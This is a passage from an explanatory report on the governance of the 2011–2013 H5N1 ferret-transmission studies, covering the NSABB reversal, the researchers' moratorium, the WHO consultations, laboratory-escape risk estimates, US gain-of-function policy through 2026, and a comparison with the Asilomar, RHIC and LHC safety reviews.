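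The advice was not binding. The editors of both journals were willing to follow it if the government found a way to share the details with scientists who needed them, but no such system existed. Experts whom WHO convened in Geneva in February concluded that nobody could create one quickly. Some doubted it would help, since the groups had used familiar techniques and a competent scientist could work out the withheld details.

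### A pause of sixty days

On 20 January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced a voluntary moratorium. Fouchier was the first signatory and Kawaoka the third. They agreed to stop two kinds of work for 60 days:

- any research on highly pathogenic H5N1 that would produce viruses more transmissible in mammals
- any experiments with live viruses of this type that had already spread between ferrets.

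Other research on H5N1 continued. NIH and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) said that they would observe the pause too.

The signatories wanted time to explain the benefits of the research and its safety measures, and to let governments consider their policies. Fouchier acknowledged the organisers had worried that a government might stop the research (CIDRAP News, *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*, 2012). Michael Osterholm, an NSABB member who became its best-known dissenter, welcomed the pause but thought 60 days was too short to agree on an international plan. He directed the University of Minnesota research centre that CIDRAP News belongs to.

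The pause did not match the board's main concern. The NSABB had discussed a moratorium on communicating results of this kind, but the researchers suspended experiments and did not mention publication. Halting experiments reduced the chance of an accident in Rotterdam or Wisconsin, but it did not protect against misuse of the papers. Withholding the papers could make the existing viruses harder for others to copy, though it did nothing to prevent an accident.

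Osterholm trusted Fouchier and Kawaoka to work safely, but he worried that publication would draw universities and vaccine companies with poorer equipment and training into the research. In that case, publishing would raise the risk of an accident as well as the risk of misuse.

Most of the argument in early 2012 was about publication. Swazo (2013), in *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, asked instead whether the scientists had been morally justified in altering the virus at all. He concluded that there was an ethical case for continuing the research, despite American security concerns.

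### The reversal

Fouchier and Kawaoka revised their papers, and the NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March 2012. It voted unanimously in favor of publishing all of Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after further scientific clarification.

The majority's main reason was that the revised papers would not help anyone misuse the research soon, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They added that Fouchier's paper should not include information that would let someone make a virus with both properties. The majority also thought the results might help health authorities recognise dangerous strains in the wild and choose vaccines to stockpile. They feared that countries where H5N1 was circulating would think the United States was withholding information that could protect them,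 and might cooperate less.

The first reason depended on a fact that the board had misunderstood in the autumn. Yong (2012), in *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*, reported that Fouchier's original paper had concentrated on how the virus spread, while the revised paper made clear that ferrets that caught it through the air did not die. Fouchier said the first version had included this information, but less explicitly. Paul Keim, the board's acting chair, suspected that members would have voted against publication again if the papers had come back unchanged.

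The public misunderstanding lasted until March. Fouchier said he had not felt free to correct it while the journal and then the board were reviewing his paper. Outsiders had caught the Brookhaven committee's mistakes because its calculations were public. The H5N1 reviewers kept the papers confidential for security reasons, so few outsiders could have noticed that the board had misread one.

Officials had also ruled out a shortened version, according to Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*, so members who still preferred their December advice had to choose between full publication and none. Fauci, whose institute had paid for the research, had asked the board to reconsider, as MDedge's *Controversy over H5N1 flu continues* recounts. Keim told reporters that a new government policy on dual-use research, issued as the board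 met, had affected his own view. He had always been concerned about what the next experiment would be, and the policy gave agencies a chance to look at it first.

On 20 April the US health secretary and Francis Collins, the director of NIH, accepted the recommendation. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Anyone could then read how the two groups had made their viruses, while the moratorium on experiments was still in force and governments had not yet decided under what conditions such work should continue.

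### Six members against

The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would directly help someone to misuse the research. His altered viruses seemed to them as harmful as the original strain. They also doubted the benefits, because H5N1 might evolve differently in nature and searching for the changes seen in the laboratory could distract from more important ones. They added that existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible flu virus before it had spread.

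On 13 April a letter from Osterholm to NIH leaked, and CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) sets out his complaints. He thought NIH had chosen an agenda and speakers that would lead the board to reverse itself, although he did not suggest a sinister motive. He objected that the experts who discussed how easily others could repeat the work did similar research themselves, and that nobody with front-line experience of controlling H5N1 spoke. He called the classified security briefing "one of the most incomplete and, dare I say, useless" he had heard, partly because it ignored careless scientists who might repeat the experiments without proper precautions. Fouchier had told the meeting about a further result that raised the same problem, so Osterholm expected the board to face another manuscript soon.

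Amy Patterson of NIH replied point by point, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). She wrote that she had sent members the draft agenda on 21 March and found no comment from Osterholm. She also wrote that officials from WHO and the US Department of Agriculture had represented the people who monitor and control the virus, and that other members had found the briefing thorough. In her account, the board members were impartial experts, and most had judged that the papers would not directly help anyone to do harm.

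Her reply is a good answer to the charge that NIH had rigged the agenda, but a weaker one to the complaint about conflicts of interest. NIH had funded both studies, and it organised the meeting that decided whether publishing them was safe. The Brookhaven reviewers had a similar conflict.

### Who could restart in January 2013

CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reported that the Geneva meeting had extended the pause until authorities settled the safety conditions for the work. After almost eight months, several leading researchers argued in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research* that some countries had met the conditions and scientists there should resume the work.

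On 23 January 2013, 40 scientists declared the moratorium over. It had lasted a year and three days, about six times as long as planned. In *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues (2013) gave three aims for the pause: to explain the benefits of the research, to describe the safety measures, and to give governments time to review their rules. They judged that some countries had met these aims and others were close. They said scientists could restart if their governments and institutions approved, but should wait in countries that had not yet decided on the conditions.

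The signatories were not entirely sure which countries were ready for the research to resume, but CIDRAP News' *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) reports that they listed the Netherlands, China and, in principle, the European Union. Canada allowed the work only at biosafety level 4, the highest. Japan was still reviewing its policies. The United States had not finished its funding rules, and the delay also held up American-funded research abroad. Fouchier could therefore restart only the work that NIH did not fund, and Kawaoka could not restart his.

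The signatories could not enforce their pledge, and they decided for themselves when they had met its aims. Governments and funders had more power to stop experiments. The US government could hold up an experiment in Rotterdam, but only if the work used American money.

Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called the end of the moratorium "premature and irresponsible". He objected that nobody independent had weighed the risks against the benefits, and that scientists and funders with a stake in the work had dominated the meetings. A *Nature* editorial also said that an independent assessment was missing, and noted that the nuclear industry routinely made quantitative ones. But it said the year had brought closer scrutiny of the claimed benefits and better explanations of the safety measures.

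Fouchier and colleagues accepted that the work was "not without risks", but concluded that the benefits were greater because a dangerous virus might emerge in nature anyway. That danger is a reason to study H5N1, but it does not by itself show that the benefits of a particular experiment exceed its risks. The benefit depends on how much the experiment reduces the natural danger, which the signatories did not estimate.

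### What the results were good for

Supporters expected the experiments to help in two main ways. Laboratories that knew which genetic changes mattered could look for them in viruses from birds and people, and governments could act early when those changes appeared. Researchers could also test whether existing vaccines and drugs worked against viruses that spread through the air. The studies had already answered a question that experts had been unable to settle, and health authorities could plan accordingly.

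Osterholm agreed that scientists should do the research, but he thought people had exaggerated its immediate usefulness. Experts from the UN Food and Agriculture Organization and elsewhere had told him that the data would not fundamentally change surveillance or control in affected countries without major new resources. Leading scientists also doubted that the research would help much with vaccines and drugs. Other critics accepted that only experiments of this kind could answer some questions, but thought those questions were too narrow to matter much for public health. They preferred safer ways of studying flu viruses.

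Much of this dispute depends on whether the virus would change in nature as it does in a laboratory, which the 2012 experiments could not settle. If it would, a list of warning signs is valuable as long as somebody is checking for them. But if the virus has many other ways to become transmissible, finding none of the listed changes could give false reassurance.

Opponents also asked which experiments could justify the risk. *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* called for special ethical scrutiny of work on agents that are virulent, likely to spread efficiently among people, genetically different from those in circulation, and new to people's immune systems.

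### How often a virus gets out

Critics had first concentrated on terrorism, but attention moved towards accidents. Selgelid (2016), in *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis that NIH commissioned, suggests that accidents may be easier to measure than deliberate misuse. Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, tried to measure them:

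1. From 2004 to 2010, American level-3 laboratories that handled the most dangerous organisms had four infections that staff failed to detect or report. A worker who does not know that she has an infection takes it home.
2. An average of 292 registered laboratories operated in those seven years, which makes 2,044 laboratory-years. Dividing four by 2,044 gives about a 0.2 per cent chance of an escape per laboratory per year.
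3. If ten laboratories do this research for ten years, the chance that none has an escape is 0.998 multiplied by itself 100 times, or 82 per cent. The chance of at least one escape is therefore 18 per cent.
4. Depending on how easily the virus spreads and how the worker travels, the chance that one infected worker starts a pandemic is between 1 and 30 per cent.

Multiplying the last two results gives a chance of roughly 0.2 to 5 per cent that the whole programme causes a pandemic. Klotz and Sylvester's headline figure was 27 per cent, a worst case that assumes a 2.4 per cent chance of escape per laboratory per year. That rate is a poor guide to flu research on ferrets because they took it from an early risk assessment of a planned laboratory for foot-and-mouth disease, a livestock disease. Their assumption of ten laboratories was reasonable, since by 2017, 14 laboratories were working on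 bird flu viruses modified to spread through the air between mammals, according to *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*.

The 0.2 per cent figure has weaknesses too. It combines many organisms and types of laboratory. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* notes that none of the infections reported from American laboratories in those years led to a death or spread to another person. Klotz and Sylvester thought the true rate was higher, because the 292 laboratories included some at other safety levels.

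Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on influenza virus transmission between ferrets*, replied that average figures did not apply to his laboratory. His staff worked in pairs, kept all experiments inside closed cabinets and isolators, wore masks and protective suits, and were vaccinated against the virus. With these precautions, he expected less than one infection every million years, and one infection that spread to another person every 33 billion years.

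Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on influenza virus transmission between ferrets"*, preferred to measure infection risk by hours worked rather than by registered laboratory, since a laboratory may stand empty for much of the year. Fauci's institute had recorded three infections in 634,500 hours of level-3 work in its own laboratories, or about a 1 per cent chance of an infection for every 2,000 hours, which is roughly one full-time working year.

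Lipsitch and Inglesby also answered the objection that American laboratories had reported no viral infections among their staff from 2004 to 2010. A record of no infections is compatible with any rate up to about three divided by the number of laboratory-years observed, because a higher rate would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of producing no cases. They added that infections had occurred in or from high-containment laboratories in China, Singapore, Taiwan, Russia and the United Kingdom, and that laboratories generally underreport infections.

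Fouchier is right that a well-run laboratory should do better than average. But his figure is so low that the method of Ord and colleagues applies to it. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that he has overestimated how well his precautions work, and that the true rate is the average of 0.2 per cent a year. The overall chance of an infection would then be about 2 in 100,000 a year, twenty times his upper limit. Several precautions might also fail together, for instance if a building fault affected all the equipment.

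Klotz argued that even a small chance of escape was unacceptable. *Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time for escape* (Klotz, 2015) multiplies a 0.03 per cent chance that a laboratory infection reaches the community by a 10 per cent chance that it then causes a pandemic. Since a pandemic could kill 140 million people, this gives about 4,200 expected deaths. In a later submission, printed in NIH's *Combined Public Comments* (2015), he complained that Fouchier had disputed the probability without addressing the number of deaths.

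A fuller assessment by Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, put the yearly chance that an American accident of this kind would cause a pandemic at between 0.002 and 0.1 per cent. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites this range and Gryphon's estimate that an outbreak of natural flu virus from a laboratory could kill between 4 million and 80 million people. If a modified virus were equally deadly, the expected toll would be between 80 and 80,000 deaths a year. Kent had thought that no government would approve a collider that was certain to kill 120 people. Unlike the physicists, the virologists could claim that their work might save lives from the same disease. But they would have had to show that it was likely to save more lives than it put at risk, and nobody independent had made that comparison when the moratorium ended.

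## The WHO consultations on H5N1 research and the rules that followed

The H5N1 dispute was mainly between American officials, two journals and two research groups, although a pandemic would have reached every country. WHO answered to nearly all of those countries, so it was the natural place for a wider review. It also had a stake in the dispute, because it relies on countries where bird flu circulates to send it virus samples, and in 2011 it had just finished a difficult negotiation over the terms for sharing them.

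### Viruses in exchange for vaccines

Bird flu viruses often come from poorer Asian countries, while most laboratories able to do complex work on them are in rich countries. Around the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sending H5N1 samples to WHO after learning that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. During the swine flu pandemic of 2009 and 2010, many developing countries complained that they had supplied viruses but had no vaccines or antiviral drugs, according to the Taipei Times (2012).

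WHO's member states tried to settle the matter in May 2011 by adopting the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Countries agreed to share flu viruses that might cause a pandemic, and those who receive the viruses agreed to share the benefits. A laboratory that gets such a virus through WHO's network must work with scientists in the country the virus came from and credit them.

News of the ferret experiments broke a few months later. Fouchier had started from an Indonesian strain. On 30 December 2011 WHO warned that the research "must not undermine this major public health achievement", in a statement that the National Academies reprinted. WHO accepted that the scientists had received their samples before negotiations on the agreement began, but wanted everyone to follow the new terms from then on.

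The statement also said that scientists should make viruses more dangerous only after identifying and reviewing all the important risks and benefits, and only when certain that the necessary protections are in place. WHO still insisted that such studies had to continue under appropriate conditions, because health authorities needed the knowledge.

The American plan to withhold the details caused a second worry. Keiji Fukuda, the WHO official in charge of the issue, said that perceived censorship could harm the agreement (Medical Xpress, 2011). A country that had supplied a virus and then could not read the results might reasonably question whether to supply another. WHO therefore had a reason to favour publication unrelated to how easily someone could misuse the papers.

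### Twenty-two people in Geneva

WHO invited 22 people to Geneva for 16 and 17 February 2012. They included Fouchier and Kawaoka, Fauci of NIH, Keim of the NSABB, editors from *Science* and *Nature*, and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. According to The Journal (2012), an Irish news site, the group also included bioethicists and the directors of flu laboratories that work with WHO. CIDRAP (2012) reports that Fukuda later explained in an email that he had mostly chosen people who had a role in the research, had sent the original viruses to WHO, or might help carry out a solution.

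This was a sensible way to choose people for a technical meeting, but it left out most of those who might have objected to the research. Fidler, a law professor at Indiana University, observed in his commentary *The WHO Meeting on Controversial H5N1 Research* that the participants did not represent the full range of views on public health, safety and security. Keim called them an important group of flu scientists, but only part of the global community that needed to be involved. WHO postponed the wider debate to a later meeting and asked participants to concentrate on who should see the findings and what to do with the altered viruses.

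WHO held the meeting in private because participants would see unpublished data. Under strict security, they read each paper in full and in shortened form, and heard brief presentations from the researchers. They also examined how the viruses had travelled from their countries of origin to the two laboratories, what agreements covered their use, and how reviewers had approved and supervised the work.

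According to the report that WHO published afterwards, the participants agreed on these main points:

- Research on H5N1, including how it spreads, should continue, and future projects should involve the countries that supplied the viruses.
- The scientists' pause should last until authorities had settled the safety conditions for the work.
- The altered viruses should stay in Rotterdam and Wisconsin for the time being. Participants considered destroying them, but saw no purpose in it because the viruses would be useful for research and surveillance.
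- The journals should eventually publish both papers in full. Before that, somebody should explain the research to the public and review the safety and security questions it raised.

Keim and Fauci disagreed with the preference for full publication. Keim welcomed the longer pause but wanted the journals to publish shortened papers during it, because he thought this would help persuade governments to spend more on flu defences. WHO's report lists the preference among its consensus points and omits both objections. Laurie Garrett of the Council on Foreign Relations told CIDRAP that the word "consensus" was questionable, since some people take it to mean unanimity. Keim's objection mattered because he led the only body that had formally assessed whether the papers could help someone make a weapon.

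Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, told CIDRAP News that the group leaned against restrictions because it included so many scientists and because WHO wanted to protect its virus-sharing agreement. He feared that officials would decide first and then try to educate the public out of its concerns. He said that "How safe is safe enough?" is a question about values that society should answer, rather than experts with a stake in the answer.

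WHO's account of its next steps gives some support to this fear. Cambodian News Update's *Update 1* (2012), a repost of a WHO note, describes a communications plan that began in March. The plan aimed to raise awareness of the value of H5N1 research, help governments respond to public anxiety, and help responsible research continue. None of these aims was to ask the public whether the research should continue.

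### What WHO could not do

WHO had no power to enforce any of this. Scientists were observing the pause voluntarily, the editors had chosen to delay the papers, and each laboratory answered to its own government. Fidler pointed out that the meeting had set no timetable for ending the pause or publishing the papers, and had not established who would decide, how, or on what criteria. He also found it inconsistent for participants to agree that health authorities urgently needed the results and then leave them waiting indefinitely.

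Fidler thought the US government had no way to stop publication once the delay ended. He added that it had put itself in the awkward position of recommending censorship of research it had approved and funded. The Dutch government did have some control, because it required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before sending his revised paper to *Science*. It granted the licence in April 2012.

The meeting's greatest influence was indirect. Fukuda had stressed that its purpose was not to second-guess earlier meetings, but according to the NSABB's findings of March 2012, the further data and explanations that Fouchier and Kawaoka gave in Geneva led to the board's second review, at which it reversed its advice.

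WHO also promised to convene a qualified group to define the safety standards for future work. Instead, it consulted scientific bodies and laboratory experts informally and compared existing standards. In July 2012, after both papers had appeared, it issued one page of guidance. CIDRAP's *WHO offers some guidance on risky H5N1 studies* (2012) summarises the guidance's six points. WHO asked research groups to think hard about their responsibilities, and wanted national authorities to approve and oversee the laboratories. It asked people reviewing findings for publication to consider laboratory safety. It said laboratories that could not control the risks should not do the work.

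The guidance did not say which biosafety level the work required, which was the most disputed question. It limited the work to laboratories at "the appropriate biosafety level", and Canada and the Netherlands later chose different levels. Governments and laboratories had the final responsibility for choosing precautions, and WHO accepted that these would vary between countries. The guidance contained nothing that would correct a laboratory that overestimated its own competence.

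### The wider discussion

In May 2012 WHO was still planning a broad consultation that would include scientists, security experts, governments and the public. It took place in Geneva from 26 to 28 February 2013, a year after the first meeting and a month after the flu researchers declared their pause over. According to the announcement reprinted by the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy (2013), WHO invited people from public health, science, research policy, security, ethics, communications and international agencies, but the list no longer included the public.

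*Gaps in the International Governance of Dual-Use Research of Concern* (Millett 2017), by a biosecurity specialist who took part in the consultation, quotes its main findings. The consultation concluded that dual-use research of concern was an issue for all countries, and that many had no system for managing its risks because they lacked money or awareness, or thought it irrelevant to them. It also concluded that oversight should cover a project from the first idea to the storage of any altered organisms, and that WHO could help with guiding principles, training and examples of good practice. A legally binding global agreement was possible in theory but would be "expensive, slow, likely impractical" and might not bring the desired benefits.

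The promised discussion took place only after the pause it was meant to inform had ended. The consultation mostly dealt with how each country might build its own system of oversight. None of the findings that Millett quotes identifies an experiment that nobody should do or addresses how much pandemic risk is acceptable.

WHO held no further consultations on the subject between then and January 2017. Millett remembers that only a narrow range of member states supported more work. He suggested that an explicit mandate from the World Health Assembly, where all member states vote, might revive the work.

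Governments could also discuss such research under the Biological Weapons Convention, but the treaty's negotiators had deliberately left research out of its bans. They banned development and the later steps towards a weapon, so that nobody would have to decide which experiments were allowed. The treaty's members discussed dual-use research of concern from 2012 to 2014. They agreed that labelling a project this way did not by itself justify banning it, but did call for closer national oversight. Interest then faded, and the final document of their 2016 review conference mentions neither the term nor the idea.

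WHO returned to the question in September 2022 with its *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences*. The framework is voluntary guidance for governments, research institutions, funders and publishers, and covers accidents, theft and misuse across all of biology. WHO has since tried to encourage publishers to adopt more consistent practices. Its *Governance of dual-use research* summarises a September 2025 meeting where journal publishers, editors and a preprint publisher compared ways to spot and handle risky papers. In 2011 the editors of *Science* and *Nature* had to work this out for themselves.

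### American money and American rules

Because there was no binding international agreement, American rules mattered most. Arms Control Law's *Lifting the Moratorium on “Gain-of-Function” Scientific Research on Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza* (2013) pointed out that the United States was the biggest funder of this research, so its conditions could reach scientists elsewhere. In the table, HHS is the US Department of Health and Human Services, which includes NIH. SARS and MERS are serious diseases caused by coronaviruses.

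| Rule | Research covered | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Policy of March 2012 | Federal research on 15 listed agents and toxins that has any of seven listed effects | The funding agency, working with the researcher's institution |
| HHS framework of February 2013 | Proposals likely to produce H5N1 viruses that spread through the air between mammals | HHS, before it funds the work |
| Policy of September 2014 | The same 15 agents and seven effects | The researcher's institution first, then the funding agency |
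| Funding pause, October 2014 to December 2017 | Work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or better at spreading between them through the air | The White House and HHS; the head of a funding agency could allow exceptions |
| HHS framework of December 2017 | Work expected to create, transfer or use a pathogen strengthened until it could cause a pandemic | The funding agency, after advice from an HHS review group |
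| Policy of May 2024 | Dual-use research on a longer list of agents, and work on strengthened pandemic pathogens | Researcher, institution and funding agency, with department-level review for the second category |
| Executive order of May 2025 | "Dangerous" gain-of-function research with federal money | The president, who told the White House science office to write new rules |
| Policy of July 2026 | Federal research on any biological agent that could have any of seven listed effects and seriously harm society | Researcher, institution and funding agency, with a government-wide review body |

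The policy of March 2012 would have changed how the ferret experiments began. Suppose Fouchier had applied for his grant after it came out:

1. The funding agency checks the list of agents, which includes highly pathogenic bird flu.
2. It checks the list of effects. The experiment is meant to make the virus spread more easily and to change which animals it infects, and both are on the list.
3. The agency asks whether someone could directly misapply the results to cause serious and widespread harm. If so, the project is dual-use research of concern.
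4. The agency and the researcher's institution write a plan to reduce the risk. They might alter the design, tighten security or agree in advance how to publish.
5. If no plan is good enough, the agency can ask the researcher to leave details out of the paper, classify the work or refuse to pay for it.

The NSABB had long argued that agencies should ask such questions early in a project, not when a paper is ready for publication. But the policy covered only federally funded research. It aimed to keep the benefits of the research while limiting misuse, so the usual result would be a plan rather than a refusal.

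On 21 February 2013 HHS added its framework for H5N1 proposals. Its criteria included whether the virus could arise in nature and whether a safer method could answer the same question. The White House published a draft policy for universities the same day, as Medical Xpress' *US government to announce new policies for dual use research* (2013) reported. The White House reasoned that researchers are often in the best position to see how someone could misuse their work. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (2013) set out stricter options for Congress, including federal review before publication and licences for researchers, but warned that they might reduce the number and quality of studies.

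The final version, released in September 2014, required scientists to tell their institutions about possible misuse. The institutions, which would receive the grant money, made the first judgment on whether a project counted as research of concern. The Scientist's *Dangerous Research Regs Released* noted that the rules did not specifically mention gain-of-function research.

### The funding pause and the secret reviewers

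A month later, on 17 October 2014, the White House and HHS went much further and stopped new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. They asked scientists who already had grants to pause voluntarily. The decision came after a summer in which staff at a CDC laboratory had been at risk of exposure to live anthrax and workers had found forgotten vials of smallpox at NIH.

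This time, officials rather than flu researchers set the terms of the pause and decided when it ended. During the three years, NIH commissioned Gryphon Scientific's risk assessment and Selgelid's ethical analysis. These gave critics some of the outside scrutiny they had asked for, although NIH had funded much of the research.

HHS ended the pause in December 2017 with a new review framework. It covered pathogens that researchers had made more transmissible or more deadly, and that were likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and cause serious illness or death. It did not cover surveillance or vaccine development. The funding agency first decided whether a proposal fell under the framework, and if so sent it to an HHS group with expertise in areas such as security, ethics and law.

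Both stages drew criticism. The group worked in private, and most scientists learned from a February 2019 report in *Science* that it had cleared new flu experiments by Fouchier and Kawaoka in 2018. It also reviewed only the projects that funders sent it. NIH decided not to refer a project on bat coronaviruses that involved a laboratory in Wuhan, because nobody had shown that those viruses infected people. After Covid-19 appeared, critics argued that outside reviewers should have made that judgment.

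The 2024 policy was meant to close such gaps. It combined the rules on dual-use research with those on pandemic pathogens, lengthened the list of agents and required researchers and their institutions to assess each project before the funding agency did. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed an executive order requiring the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days.

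### From managing the research to banning it

The order also told agencies to stop paying for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries of concern, such as China and Iran, and in other countries with inadequate oversight. They were to suspend the rest of this research at least until the new policy was ready. The policy is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the order's deadline, and NIH announced it on 28 July.

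Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), a legal summary, lists seven outcomes that can make research dangerous, such as increasing transmissibility or reviving an extinct agent. They are essentially the seven effects from 2012, when research with these effects needed a management plan. The government now will not fund a project that seeks or achieves one of these outcomes, or has a substantial risk of doing so, if the result could seriously harm society. The new policy drops the list of 15 agents, so the ban can apply to any organism.

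In the essay *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson (2026), a virologist who campaigns against such work, reads the ban as covering experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. He also notes that a footnote extends it to mirror organisms, which participants at the 2025 Asilomar meeting had discussed.

A second category, potential dangerous research, covers projects that might produce one of the outcomes but do not pose a substantial risk of it. They can get federal money only if an independent government-wide body confirms that they fall outside the ban. Researchers must attest in writing to their own assessment, and their institutions must reassess approved projects at least once a year. If a project may have crossed into the banned category, the researcher must stop work immediately and give notice within 24 hours. Breaking the rules can cost an institution its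 grant and make it ineligible for up to five years.

Much will depend on the boundary between the two categories. The ferret experiments would be easy to classify because their aim was to make the virus airborne. Studies with other aims are harder to classify. For example, a researcher who changes a flu virus to learn how it escapes a vaccine cannot always know beforehand whether it will also spread more easily, and must estimate whether that risk is substantial or merely not trivial.

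The American Society for Microbiology objected that the categories are too broad and that stopping the research in them would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, would rather spend money on safer facilities and training. His argument is strongest for studies that might protect people from a virus that already infects them. It is weaker for viruses that exist only because a laboratory made them, since better training makes an escape less likely but still possible.

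By mid-November 2026, agencies must put the policy into practice and the government must publish its lists of foreign countries, institutions and individuals of concern. The new review body is closer to the independent reviewer that critics wanted in 2013, although CIDRAP describes it as a government board set up by the agencies that fund the research. The ban does not cover privately funded research, but an interagency group will consider whether to regulate it. For now, a company could pay to repeat the ferret experiments if it met the separate federal rules on who may hold dangerous pathogens.

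## What the reviews got right and wrong, compared

The table applies the six questions raised by the atomic bomb to four later reviews. The answers for the LHC come mostly from *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, also by Johnson, the legal scholar who wrote about Brookhaven.

| | Asilomar, 1975 | RHIC, 1999 | LHC, 2003–2008 | H5N1, 2011–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who convened it? | Scientists in the field, with the US National Academy of Sciences | The laboratory's director | CERN | The US government and WHO; the researchers declared their own pause |
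| Who judged? | About 150 people, mostly researchers in the field | Four physicists funded by the department responsible for the laboratory | In the last round, five physicists from CERN's theory division | A US advisory board and WHO's invited experts; the researchers decided when to restart |
| On what evidence? | Expert judgment, with few data | Theory, and the survival of the Moon | Theory, and the survival of dense stars | Two confidential papers and expert opinion |
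| Against what threshold? | No number | No number | No number | No number |
| With what stopping power? | A voluntary halt, then conditions on NIH grants | Advice only | Advice only | Advice and a voluntary pause; NIH could withhold money |
| Was it reopened? | Yes, and NIH relaxed the rules from 1979 | Once, after outside criticism, but not after later upgrades | Yes, as theory changed | Yes, and the board reversed its advice |

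### Late reviews by interested people

All four reviews started late. The ferret experiments were over before the US board saw the papers. Brookhaven's director appointed his panel the year before the collider started, and AI Impacts thinks the physicists published their assessments only because of unexpected press attention. CERN was already building the LHC in 2001, when theorists showed that it might make black holes.

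The biologists did better, because they stopped before anyone had done the experiments that worried them most, and they publicised the danger themselves. But they had little warning either. Grace found no evidence that anyone foresaw the new technique many years ahead, and little sign that the conference tried to deal with dangers more than fifteen years away.

Every organiser also had a stake in the work. Berg and his colleagues still halted their own experiments, so having a stake did not always make organisers lenient. But Grace reports that Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed researchers who thought their own experiments were safe but agreed that other people's might not be. Pollack, whose telephone call started the affair, said he would probably have explained the danger away if his own work had been affected. Grace argues that if researchers judged their own experiments safer only because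 they knew them best, discussion among experts should have quickly removed the difference.

The LHC had the least independent reviewers. The five members of its 2007 safety group relied on the black hole study by Giddings and Mangano. Mangano was one of the five, and Giddings was expecting a visiting position at CERN while he worked on the study. In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), Johnson wrote that this work "brazenly lacks independence", although he also thought the odds of disaster were very slight.

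CERN could reply that almost everyone qualified has some connection to it. By its own account, half the world's particle physicists come there for their research, and Johnson suspects it may be impossible to find one outside their circle of acquaintances. This makes it hard to choose independent physicists, but a laboratory can still pay some of these physicists to argue the opposite case, as Calogero proposed, or add people trained in other fields.

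### No number and no outside veto

None of the reviewers started with a figure for acceptable risk. Dar and colleagues at CERN calculated an upper limit of 2 × 10⁻⁸ on the risk from Brookhaven's collider and then called that figure safe. AI Impacts says they considered this risk acceptable, but they had not chosen the figure beforehand, so the experiment could not have failed to meet it. Regulators in other fields choose a number first. Johnson notes that the US Environmental Protection Agency and Food and Drug Administration often act when there is a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person.

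A threshold helps only if reviewers can estimate the risk to compare with it. In 1975 nobody could do that for a new bacterium. In the H5N1 dispute, Fouchier's estimate of how often his laboratory would have an infection was about 2,000 times lower than the average that Klotz and Sylvester had calculated. A threshold agreed in advance would have given the two sides something definite to argue about, but each could have used its own estimate to claim that the work passed or failed.

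No outside international body could have stopped any of this work. WHO could only advise, and CERN, though an intergovernmental organisation, was running the experiment itself. Brookhaven had no outside regulator in the United States either. When Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, it created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission but gave it almost no authority over the government's own nuclear research. Johnson writes that in the 1990s a task force at the commission concluded that outside regulation would remove an "inherent conflict of interest", but the proposed reform stalled.

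Of the outside bodies, the Cambridge city council came closest to having a veto. Time reported that Harvard and MIT, at the council's request, suspended work at the third of NIH's four laboratory levels while the citizens' board studied the matter.

### Why some halts held

Researchers seem to have kept to both the 1974 moratorium and the 2012 H5N1 pause, and both fields were small. Grace cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who suspects that the small field made agreement easier in the 1970s, and that competition and commercial pressure would make it harder now.

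Funding helps explain why the later rules lasted, though not why biologists observed the 1974 moratorium, which no funder enforced. NIH paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It used this leverage in 1980, after Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to treat two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without authorisation. NIH penalised him on his existing grants and made it harder for him to get new ones for three years. Companies did not depend on NIH, but Grace found that they followed the rules more rigorously than most universities. They had more money to spend on safety and strong incentives to comply.

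Two less successful attempts suggest that a small field is not enough. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission. The historians Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser, writing in Issues in Science and Technology, say that physicists who wanted credit for their discoveries refused. Szilard then asked journals to record when papers arrived but delay publishing them until it seemed safe, and some agreed. Soviet physicists noticed fewer papers on fission, took this as confirmation that nuclear weapons were possible, and pressed their government harder to take the weapons seriously.

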